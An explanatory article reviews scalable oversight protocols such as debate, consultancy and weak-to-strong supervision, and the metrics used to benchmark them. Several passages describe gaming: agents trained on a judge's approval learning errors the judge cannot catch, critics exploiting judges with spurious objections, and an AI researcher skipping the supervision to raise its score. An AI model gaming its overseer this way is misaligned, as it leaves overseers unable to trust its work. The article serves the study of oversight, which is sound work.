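# Benchmarking scalable oversight protocols, and how the benchmarks lose validity under optimisation

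## What scalable oversight protocols are and what it means to benchmark one

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that may be better than its supervisor at the task. A scalable oversight protocol is a fixed procedure that a weaker overseer uses to judge or train a stronger AI. The overseer, who may be a person or a smaller model, is called the judge, and the stronger AI is called the agent.

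In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more frequent. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human could reliably tell whether such code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) states that language models had already passed the point at which typical people could consistently evaluate them without help.

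Tasks can be hard to oversee for reasons other than length and complexity. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are most concerned with tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of an AI. If raters all err in the same direction, averaging more ratings will not remove the error.

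### Five protocols and one question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) explains the best-known protocol with a much larger version of the question "How many prime numbers are there below 1,000?" For 1,000, the answer is 168. Suppose that the judge can add, subtract and test a single number for primality, but doesn't have the patience to test a thousand.

In **debate**, two agents see the question, state their answers and then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one agent's win is the other's loss. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 1,000, and Alice answers 169, which is one too many. The rules require her to give a count for each half of the range as well. She gives 95 below 500, which is correct, and 74 from 500 upwards, which should be 73. Bob points to the upper half. Alice divides it again,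 into 37 and 37, and Bob points to the second count, which is one too high. After about ten halvings a single number remains, perhaps 899, and Alice has to maintain that it is prime. The judge finds that 899 is 29 × 31, and Bob wins. Had Alice answered 168, Bob would have had no error to point to. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and his co-authors treat whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question.

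Irving and colleagues expect much of debate because of an argument from complexity theory. Let *H* be a judge who runs in polynomial time, and so can make only quick checks. If a single agent answers a question *q* with *x* and the judge checks the answer, the method covers the class NP, the problems for which some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true. With an opponent, the condition becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), which means that Alice has a statement *x* that convinces the judge whatever reply *y* Bob gives. Each further turn adds another quantifier, and with polynomially many turns the method covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The proof assumes perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy, and it doesn't guarantee anything about human judges or trained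 models.

Later experimenters have varied the rules of debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies a proposer-critic form, in which one agent proposes an answer and the other decides whether to agree. The critic does not have to oppose an answer it thinks is right.

**Consultancy** is debate without the opponent. One consultant argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) devised it as a baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter tells the consultant which answer to defend, and picks the wrong one half the time. A consultant told to defend 169 can confidently list 899 among the primes, and no opponent will point the judge to the error. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows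 that a reviewer who checks one of *J* requirements at random will catch a false claim with probability at least 1/*J*. For a list of a thousand numbers with one error, that chance is one in a thousand. Michael and colleagues deliberately chose this weak protocol to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which the raters cannot tell true from false and the model has learned only to sound truthful. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer, which is much closer to how people use a chatbot.

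**Critique** adds written criticism to the agent's answer without changing the answer itself. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write such criticism, on the assumption that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. A critic of the prime count need only write that 899 is 29 × 31, which the judge can check by multiplying. Critique is similar to debate, since a proposer-critic debate with no rebuttals amounts to critique followed by a verdict. Relying on what the critic writes has a particular weakness, because a model may be able to tell that an answer is flawed but fail to put the flaw into words. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap and found no clear trend for it to close in larger models.

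**Amplification** splits the question into parts. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start with a human expert *H* and an agent *X*, and write Amplify<sup>*H*</sup>(*X*) for the human working with several copies of the agent. To count the primes below 1,000, the human has one copy of *X* count those below 500 and another count those from 500 to 999, then adds the results. Training then teaches *X* to give the total directly. The improved *X* can help with a larger range, and the cycle repeats. At first *X* answers at random, so it learns only from tiny questions that the human can settle alone, then moves on to larger ones. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the human must be able to see how a task divides into smaller components and to perform very small instances of it. Its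 example is defending a computer network, which divides into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. It is far from clear that every task worth overseeing divides as neatly as a count of primes. Amplification also has no equivalent of Bob, the debater with a stake in finding the wrong sub-answer, so an error goes into the total unless the human notices it.

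**Weak-to-strong supervision** gives the judge no help. A weak model labels a large set of examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels. For example, the weak model might mark thousands of statements like "there are 168 primes below 1,000" as true or false and get many wrong. The strong model could learn to reproduce the errors. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better, because a strong model may already be able to do the task, in which case the labels only have to show which task to do. They contrast this with scalable oversight in a narrower sense, which aims to improve the supervision itself, but note that one experimental set-up can compare both.

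### Two uses: verdicts and rewards

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, distinguish two purposes a protocol can serve. It can catch false or harmful outputs at the moment of use, in which case it runs each time someone must decide whether to accept a model's answer. Or it can supply the reward in training, so that honesty becomes the agent's best policy. The protocol may then no longer be needed after training, because an agent that has learned from many debates can state its answer without an opponent or judge.

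A wrong verdict at the moment of use leads to one bad decision. In training, the same judge evaluates the agent repeatedly, so any regular mistake the judge makes can shape what the agent learns. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer teaches the agent that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

Most experiments measure the accuracy of a judge's verdicts, even when the experimenters care about using those verdicts as rewards. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In theory, debate is guaranteed to give accurate supervision only when the debaters have finished training against the judge. The researchers prompted existing models to debate without this training, and used the judge's accuracy as a proxy for the protocol's value as a training signal.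 This is a sensible first check, but it does not show how well the judge would do against an agent trained against it.

### How to test oversight of a superior

Testing these protocols seems paradoxical, because if the judge cannot tell whether the agent is right, it is not clear how anyone else can. Experimenters can resolve this by choosing a case in which they know the answer and the judge does not.

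Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) and called it "sandwiching". Researchers find a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then try to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. Her main example was health advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been trained on a vast amount of text about illnesses and remedies and could plausibly have given better advice than strangers on the internet, but by default its advice resembled theirs. The challenge was to get the better advice from it without a doctor's help.

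Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned this into an experimental procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts use a protocol to try to make the model do the task reliably. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written, and they stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts examine the result only after that. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the protocol and repeat the experiment. The aim is a protocol that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because there will be no expert to check the results of a truly superhuman system.

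The full procedure is laborious, and Bowman and colleagues immediately simplified it. They used multiple-choice questions with existing answer keys, so the ground truth (the correct answers, hidden from the judge) replaced the experts. Kenton and colleagues kept that shortcut and replaced the non-expert humans with weak language models, which cost less and allow faster iteration. For the prime question, the experimenter stores the correct answer, 168, in a file, a small model judges the arguments, and a script compares its verdict with the stored answer. Some protocols still use a separate evaluator. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), an expert who takes no part in producing the output assesses how closely it matches what a non-expert user intended.

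Experimenters have several ways to make the judge weaker than the agent:

- Michael and his co-authors hid information. Their debaters had read a short story and the judge had not, and saw only the quotations that the debaters chose to reveal.
- Bowman's team rationed time, allowing five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.
- Kenton's group relied, in part of their study, on a plain difference in ability between models with the same information.
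- Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave the agent a calculator and the judge none.

The assumed gap between the model and unaided participants may not appear in the data. In each of Bowman's two groups of five, one participant beat the model unaided, and the team excluded both from the results because sandwiching requires the model to outperform unaided participants. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) later reanalysed the same data and found that, on the factual questions, participants who went beyond one turn of conversation with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that people may simply have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. A person following that rule can beat both the model's score and their own unaided score without any skill at spotting the model's errors, and the advantage shrinks as models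 become able to answer whatever the person can.

The agent's dishonesty is usually artificial as well. Experimenters tell a cooperative model to defend wrong answers, so their results depend on the assumption that a model lying on instruction behaves reasonably like a misaligned one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their own results depend on this assumption.

### What a benchmark is, and what optimises against it

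A benchmark of oversight protocols consists of a set of tasks with known answers, a choice of models for agent and judge, the rules each protocol follows, and a score. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles as tasks. They tested five pairs of models, including one with Qwen3.5-122B as the agent and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B as the judge. The rules called for one round of answers and two of speeches, and the score gave equal weight to the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. Changing any of these can change which protocol scores higher, so a claim that "debate beats consultancy" applies to a particular combination of tasks, models, rules and score.

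Such a score becomes weaker evidence about a protocol as optimisation pressure on the score increases. Optimisation pressure is how hard something has been selected or trained to raise a score. On these benchmarks, it can come from the agent, the researcher, or general progress in AI.

The agent exerts optimisation pressure when training rewards the judge's approval. Suppose the judge tests for primes by trying divisors up to 20. An agent that lists 897 as prime loses, because 897 divides by 3, but the judge would accept 899, whose smallest prime factor is 29. Training favours the second kind of error even if the agent has no intention to deceive. When approval rises in this way while the answers get no better, the agent is judge hacking. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same of research written by AI that developers have trained on human approval, where the remaining mistakes will tend to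 be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

A researcher can optimise against a benchmark without training anything. Someone who tries forty prompts for the debaters and reports the best has selected partly for luck and for quirks of those particular questions. Burns and colleagues disclosed that they had checked their methods against the ground truth many times during development, so it matters that they held out their largest model and about half of their language tasks. The researcher may also be an AI. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes copies of its model Claude searching for better methods of weak-to-strong supervision. One copy found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, and instructed the strong model to pick that answer and skip the weak teacher. Anthropic detected this and disqualified the entry, which had skipped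 the supervision that the score was supposed to measure.

General progress has no such target, but it also spoils benchmarks. A judge that can write a three-line program will find the 168 primes without help, so it will get full marks with debate, with consultancy or with no protocol at all. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates the things it compares. Headroom is the gap that remains between the scores and the maximum. When Elasky and colleagues looked for tasks in 2026, they found that most of the available benchmarks were either saturated or unreliably labelled, and they took the hardest they could find. Even so, Qwen3.5-35B, one of their weak judges, could solve 65% of the programming problems alone.

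## The scores: judge accuracy, agent score difference and performance gap recovered

Most studies of debate compare protocols by judge accuracy, the share of the judge's verdicts that match the ground truth. This is a natural score for someone who has to act on the verdicts. But it counts accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one equally, so a judge can score well by favouring whichever verdict is usually correct.

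### When a judge leans to one verdict

Suppose an agent gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and two judges each decide which to accept. One accepts almost everything. The other checks the answers and is sometimes too strict.

| | Right, accepted (TP) | Right, rejected (FN) | Wrong, accepted (FP) | Wrong, rejected (TN) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting judge | 79 | 1 | 19 | 1 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.11 |
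| Checking judge | 62 | 18 | 4 | 16 | 78% | 0.72 | 0.49 |

The trusting judge has the higher accuracy, although it accepts 19 of the 20 wrong answers and the checking judge accepts only four.

Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The F1 score for right answers is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which equals 1 if the judge makes no mistakes. For wrong answers, TN replaces TP. The trusting judge gets 0.89 on right answers but 0.09 on wrong ones, while the checking judge gets 0.85 and 0.59. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because the share of right answers varied between their settings, and because consultancy made their judges more likely to agree with the agent. Plain accuracy would have rewarded this tendency wherever the agent was usually right.

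The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the verdicts track the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one who is always wrong. It uses all four counts (right answers accepted and rejected, and wrong answers accepted and rejected), so it falls if an agent learns to get wrong answers accepted or a critic learns to get right answers rejected. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tracked a judge's MCC while training an agent against that judge, and treated a fall as the sign of judge hacking.

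A falling MCC may only mean that the agent has got better, because MCC still depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, though less than accuracy does. The checking judge above accepts 77.5% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If the agent improves until 95 of its 100 answers are right, and the judge keeps the same error rates, MCC drops from 0.49 to 0.29 and macro-F1 from 0.72 to 0.57. In the single-player baseline of the 2026 study, which trained the agent against the judge with no opponent, the agent's accuracy eventually fell along with the MCC, so an improving agent can't explain that part of the decline.

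A simple safeguard when reporting accuracy is to include the score of a judge who always accepts the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues argue that an oversight protocol should have to beat this kind of deference. In one of their studies, 192 people judged questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so a participant could score 75% by always agreeing with it. Reading the model's arguments for both answers gave no overall advantage over talking to it without them, but it did improve accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong.

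The same effect can reverse a ranking of protocols. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, a consultant free to choose its answer was right on 88% of questions about a text that the judge could not read. The judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. Because the consultant was usually right, this judge was more accurate than judges of an open debate, in which one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. But the debate judges were much better at detecting when the chosen answer was wrong, which matters most if the verdicts are to serve as rewards.

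### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this problem with an extreme, imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the agent chooses any answer it likes and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would have had an accuracy above 90% despite involving no oversight. If the agent started lying on every question, accuracy would fall to zero without any change in how the judge behaved.

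Their alternative is the agent score difference (ASD), which measures how much better the agent does with the judge by telling the truth. For each question, the experimenter runs the protocol twice. In one run the agent argues for the true answer, and *p*<sub>T</sub> is the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. In the other the agent argues for the false answer, and *p*<sub>F</sub> is the probability that the judge gives to the false one. Then:

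ASD = ln *p*<sub>T</sub> − ln *p*<sub>F</sub>

If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive ASD means the agent scores higher by telling the truth, and a negative one means it scores higher by lying. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. They do in one special case, a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously, because the judge sees both sides argued in either run. Then *p*<sub>F</sub> = 1 − *p*<sub>T</sub>, and the ASD only expresses how strongly the judge favours the truth.

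ASD and accuracy can rank the same two protocols in opposite orders. Suppose an agent is truthful 90% of the time. Under OpenTrust the judge is right 90% of the time, but *p*<sub>T</sub> and *p*<sub>F</sub> are both 1, so the ASD is ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. A debate judge that gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 and samples its verdicts accordingly is right only 80% of the time, but its ASD is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Despite OpenTrust's higher accuracy, an agent trained under it would have no reason to prefer the truth.

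The logarithm can mislead too. A judge that gives a truthful agent a probability of 0.02 and a liar 0.005 also has an ASD of ln 4 = 1.39, although it believes neither of them and its verdicts are useless. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on the Brier score, a squared-error measure of how far a probability is from the truth, mainly because the logarithm becomes infinite when a probability reaches zero. Their Brier formula simplifies to 2(*p*<sub>T</sub> − *p*<sub>F</sub>), which ranges from −2 to 2. It gives the debate judge 1.2 and the judge that believes neither agent 0.03. A published ASD is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

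Averaging ASDs can also hide rare failures, as the paper acknowledges. A protocol can reward honesty on almost every question and still reward a lie on the one that matters, such as whether a piece of code has a security hole. The paper suggests reporting the worst ASDs as well as the mean.

### What an agent would do with these incentives

ASD describes the incentive, and a further formula is needed to predict how the agent responds. Let *q* be the probability that the agent argues for the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues define the expected agent score (EAS) as the score an agent can expect given that tendency:

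EAS = *q* ln *p*<sub>T</sub> + (1 − *q*) ln *p*<sub>F</sub>

Setting *q* to one half reproduces assigned consultancy. They model an agent that responds to incentives with *q* = *e*<sup>ASD/β</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>ASD/β</sup>). When β is close to zero, the agent almost always argues for whichever answer gives it the higher score, and when β is very large, it chooses almost at random. With the debate judge from the example, the agent tells the truth four times out of five when β = 1. With OpenTrust, it tells the truth half the time for any β, so an accuracy of 90% would become 50% once the agent had no motive for honesty beyond its score. The expected judge score weights the judge's score by the same probabilities, so it reflects both how honest the agent would be and how well the judge would do.

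EAS is mainly meant for prediction. If agents with a higher EAS also have a higher ASD, the advantage of honesty may keep growing as agents become more persuasive. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found this pattern for debate, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a simultaneous debate between identical debaters both scores depend only on *p*<sub>T</sub>. With β = 1, raising *p*<sub>T</sub> from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the ASD from 1.39 to 2.20 and the EAS from −0.50 to −0.33. Whenever the judge already favours the truth, raising *p*<sub>T</sub> must raise both scores. Measuring persuasiveness on a different task would give a better test.

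### A test on 100 maths problems

The accompanying Python package, SOlib, calculates these scores for any protocol a programmer can write as a series of calls to an agent followed by a probability from a judge. The user supplies the models and a set of questions with known answers. The package assigns the agent an answer to defend, runs the protocol once for each answer and compares the results.

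Their own experiment was a small demonstration on 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong answer to each problem. It was instructed to prefer errors of method, since an agent with a calculator would be unlikely to make arithmetic errors. GPT-4o mini was the judge. The five agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one.

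Besides debate and consultancy, the experiments also covered two simpler arrangements. In NaiveJudge, the judge gives its probabilities without hearing from the agent, and the agent's score depends on agreeing with what the judge already thinks. Propaganda is a simplified form of RLHF in which the judge reads a single argument for one answer and says how likely that answer is.

| Protocol | ASD (Brier, maximum 2) | Expected judge score (0 is best) |
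|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | −0.16 to −0.14 |
| NaiveJudge | 1.24 | −0.24 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | −0.34 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | −0.63 to −0.55 |

Debate ranked first on both scores. It made no significant difference whether the debaters had two turns or four, or whether they spoke simultaneously or in sequence. On the Brier scale, an ASD of 1.38 for simultaneous debate means that the judge gave the true answer a probability of about 0.85 on average. (The similar figure of 1.39 in the earlier example was on the logarithmic scale.) NaiveJudge's 1.24 corresponds to about 0.81, so debate added about four percentage points. This is a modest gain for a protocol meant for questions that the judge can't answer, but the judge was already good at these problems, which left little room for a larger one.

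In consultancy, the judge believed a truthful consultant only 14 to 18 points more than a lying one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that letting the judge question the agent makes the judge easier to manipulate, because they see this as the difference between consultancy and Propaganda. But the agents' prompts also differed. The consultant was told that it didn't matter whether its arguments were correct, and that its sole goal was to convince the judge. In debate and Propaganda, the agent was told to argue as well as it could for its answer, true or not, but wasn't given the same permission to use bad arguments. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the judge's questions from the effect of the prompt.

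### Performance gap recovered

Weak-to-strong supervision often has no verdict to score, only a trained model. For this case Burns and colleagues defined performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In their experiments, the floor is the weak model's accuracy, the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on the correct answers, and the result is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels. If these are 60%, 80% and 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 means it did as well as if all the labels had been correct. Because PGR is a fraction, researchers can use it to compare tasks of different difficulty. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Strong models usually recovered only about a tenth of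 the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

The fraction depends heavily on the floor. The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues reports that debate recovered 45% of a gap. Their debate-trained agent reached a peak accuracy of 74.74% on held-out maths problems, the single-player baseline reached 72.63%, and an agent whose reward came from an automatic answer checker reached 77.30%. They took the baseline as the floor:

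(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

Burns and colleagues would have used the weak supervisor. The judge model solved 66.70% of the same problems when it attempted them itself, and with that as the floor:

(74.74 − 66.70) / (77.30 − 66.70) = 8.04 / 10.60 = 76%

Both figures are correct. The 45% measures what the opponent added to training against a judge. The 76% also includes the gain from training without an opponent, which is already 56% measured from the same floor. But the similarity between the 45% and the "about half" from the weak-to-strong experiments doesn't show that the two methods work about equally well.

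PGR is also unstable when the floor and ceiling are close, because a small change in accuracy then changes the fraction a lot. In the 2026 study the gap was under five points. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its 95% interval, 73.69%, the PGR would be 23%. If instead the ceiling were at the lower end of its own interval, 75.85%, the PGR would be 66%. The gain of about two points in accuracy is easier to interpret than any of these PGR values.

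PGR can stop making sense when the teacher's score is close to the ceiling or above it. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, trained Llama 3 8B on labels from Mistral 7B. On GSM8K the teacher scored 11.6%, the ceiling was 12.6% and the student scored 9.2%, so a loss of 2.4 points became a PGR of −2.43. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the teacher's 89.4% was higher than the ceiling of 89.1%, and Guo and Yang rightly declared PGR invalid. The formula would have given −2 to their best student, which scored 90.0%, above both teacher and ceiling, but about +9 to a student that scored 86.6%, below both.

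Wen, Qiu and colleagues avoided this by choosing their models for the performance gap between them. They paired a half-billion-parameter teacher, which still did better than chance, with a four-billion-parameter student. Their paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gives the technical details of Anthropic's experiment with copies of Claude.

PGR can mislead when comparing different pairs of models, even when the gap between floor and ceiling is wide. If a larger student raises the result from 70% to 72% and the ceiling from 80% to 90%, with the floor still at 60%, PGR falls from 0.5 to 0.4 even though the student improved. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) finds no meaningful pattern in how PGR varied across weak teachers, and reports test accuracy instead. PGR also depends on when training stops. Burns and colleagues found that on language tasks, PGR was 15 percentage points higher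 when they used the correct answers to choose the best stopping point than when they trained to the end. They describe this as cheating, because nobody supervising a superior model would have those answers.

PGR also doesn't show whether the weak teacher was worth using. Anyone who trained the teacher on correct labels could have trained the strong model on those labels directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds a second ratio, the error of a strong model trained only on the small correct set divided by the error of the student trained on weak labels. (Strictly, both are errors in excess of the lowest achievable.) Suppose the teacher's error is 20%, the ceiling's 5% and the student's 8%, which gives a high PGR of 0.8. If the strong model trained on the small correct set has an error of 6%, the second ratio is 0.75, and the experimenter would have done better without the teacher.

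### When the agent improves and the judge gets worse

Policy accuracy is the share of the trained agent's own answers that are correct. It would be natural to expect it to rise and fall with judge accuracy, since better verdicts should produce a better agent. The two can move in opposite directions, because training changes which mistakes are left for the judge to find. Suppose that the judge accepts every right answer, and that training has the following effect on 100 answers:

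| | Right | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Policy accuracy | Judge accuracy | Judge's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| After training | 75 | 5 | 20 | 75% | 80% | 95% |

The agent has learned to solve 15 more problems, so policy accuracy has risen. It has also stopped making most of the mistakes the judge could detect and makes more of those it can't, so judge accuracy has fallen by ten points. Approval has risen by 25 points, 15 from better answers and ten from judge hacking.

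Something like this has happened in real training runs. According to Kenton and colleagues, *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent's answers became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues saw a milder version when they weakened their judge and told both debaters to mislead it. The judge did worse, but the agent's peak accuracy was about the same as without those instructions. Conversely, judge accuracy would be 100% if the agent got half its answers wrong in obvious ways.

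### Which score for which use

Judge accuracy is the right score to start with when a protocol will be used to decide whether to accept an agent's answers, provided that the experimenter reports it separately for right and wrong answers and includes the score of a judge who accepts every answer. The agent's error rate in the test should also be close to the rate expected in use. Accuracy measured with consultants who are wrong half the time is weak evidence of how well a judge would assess an assistant that is wrong one time in ten.

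For a protocol meant to supply rewards, ASD is the better guide before any training, because it measures whether the protocol would reward honesty and doesn't depend on how honest today's models are. Once an agent has been trained, policy accuracy shows directly whether the rewards improved it. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) use policy accuracy for this reason in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, where they select answers by a judge's approval. Macro-F1 or MCC can then help explain the result, for instance by showing that the judge began to fail before the agent did.

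PGR has little use beyond comparing tasks on which raw accuracies mean different things. It needs a wide gap between floor and ceiling accuracy, and it should be reported with a stated floor and the three accuracies used to calculate it.

All of these scores require the ground truth. Outside an experiment, the only number available may be the judge's approval, which can be measured without it. In the single-player run of the 2026 study, approval kept rising while the agent's answers got worse.

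## What has to be held equal for a fair comparison

Experiments on two protocols can differ in more than the protocol. If a judge gets 75% with debate and 65% with consultancy, the ten-point gap may come from the opposing debater, but it may also come from a longer transcript, a better prompt or an easier set of answers. An experimenter can attribute the gap to the opposing debater only after making everything else equal.

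### What the judge reads

**Information.** When the debaters have read a text and the judge hasn't, debate can raise accuracy just by giving the judge the missing evidence. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debate helped most judges on such tasks, but letting them read the text helped more. The gain from debate therefore doesn't show that hearing arguments makes a judge reason better. Kenton and colleagues point to an earlier reading-comprehension study by Khan and colleagues, in which verified quotations alone helped the judge more than quotations with arguments, which suggests that the arguments may have hurt. Debate and consultancy also supply different evidence, because debaters quote passages for both answers and a consultant quotes for only one. The simplest remedy is to let everyone read the whole text. If the text has to stay hidden from the judge, researchers can add a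 condition in which the judge sees the debaters' quotations without their arguments.

**Length and compute.** Protocols with the same number of rounds can produce different amounts of text. With a limit of 150 words per turn, three rounds of debate contain up to 900 words of argument, while three rounds of consultancy contain up to 450, plus the judge's questions. If debate wins, the extra text or compute could be the reason. Elasky and colleagues tested this by adding a second consultant, which raised macro-F1 by an insignificant 0.021 with one pair of models and lowered it by 0.056 with another. This is evidence that more one-sided argument doesn't help, but the second consultant proposed and defended its own answer, so the first answer got no more scrutiny than before. A closer match would let one consultant write as much about an answer as both debaters together. Gould and colleagues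 used a token-matched control in their self-play study. The imbalance is larger still in training, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that debate used more compute than their single-player baseline.

**Prompts.** Researchers usually care more about the protocol they are proposing than about the baseline, and may spend longer improving the proposed protocol's prompts. A badly prompted baseline then looks like a weak protocol. Elasky and colleagues' first judge prompt told the judge to treat the agent's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. When they removed these and similar instructions, the judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 with consultancy but barely changed with debate. This eliminated about half of debate's advantage on that pair of models.

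### Assigned and open consultancy

In assigned consultancy, the judge hears only an argument for the wrong answer on half of the questions, whereas a debate judge always hears someone argue for the right one. Kenton and colleagues concede that this makes assigned consultancy easy to beat.

Suppose a judge accepts a consultant's answer 80% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If the consultant is assigned the right answer on half the questions, the judge's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%. If the consultant instead chooses its answer and is right on 84% of questions, as it was when Kenton and colleagues gave it no more information than the judge, accuracy rises to 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.4 = 73.6%, although the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A debate that scored 70% would beat consultancy with assigned answers but lose to consultancy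 with chosen answers, so beating assigned consultancy doesn't show that debate would improve on an ordinary chatbot, which chooses its own answers.

Fabien Roger proposed the open version as a stronger baseline in *Open consultancy* (2024). During training, the agent picks an answer and justifies it, the judge estimates the probability that the answer is right, and the agent receives that probability as its reward. After training, the user takes the answer that the agent picks. If true answers are easier to argue for, even a deceptive agent will learn to give them, because lying lowers its reward.

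Roger argues that consultancy can beat debate when the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. In Roger's example, arguments for the right answer are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any single argument is mostly noise. A debate judge compares two noisy impressions and is right little more than half the time. A consultant that can't predict the noise gets the most reward by choosing the right answer every time. Roger assumes, among other things, that hearing two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either is. One commenter objected that letting the judge compare arguments is most of the point of debate. A non-expert who heard only one side might accept a plausible argument that √3 is rational, or a plausible argument that it is irrational. In that case, consultancy wouldn't reward the consultant more for arguing for the right answer.

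Open consultancy also provides no one to notice a sincere mistake. Commenting on the study by Kenton and colleagues, Roger describes open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, which can't catch the model's errors. Most experiments called open consultancy also don't train the consultant. Kenton and colleagues kept only the assigned consultancies in which the consultant was defending the answer it would have given anyway. This shows how a judge treats a consultant with no motive to lie, but not whether rewarding persuasion keeps the consultant honest.

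The assigned version is also worth keeping. A researcher who had used it replied to Roger that he wanted to measure how much information a protocol gives the judge, which is hard to see when deferring to the model already yields 90% accuracy. Starting every protocol at 50% makes the accuracies comparable. Recchia and colleagues add that the even split between right and wrong answers gives an experiment equal power on both. They also note that a judge who knows which answer a capable model would choose may be too impressed to check that answer, and random assignment can't test this because it hides the model's choice. Assigned consultancy is therefore a reasonable diagnostic, but deciding whether debate is worth the resources it takes requires comparing it with open consultancy.

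Whichever version an experimenter uses, the **share of correct answers** has to be the same in both protocols, or a more accurate agent will be mistaken for better oversight, as with OpenTrust. Equal shares don't make the comparison fully fair, because an agent that chooses its own answer tends to be wrong on hard questions, whereas an agent assigned its answer is wrong on a random half. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why their judges caught fewer errors in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. Elasky and colleagues avoided the problem by generating each answer once and reusing it in every protocol.

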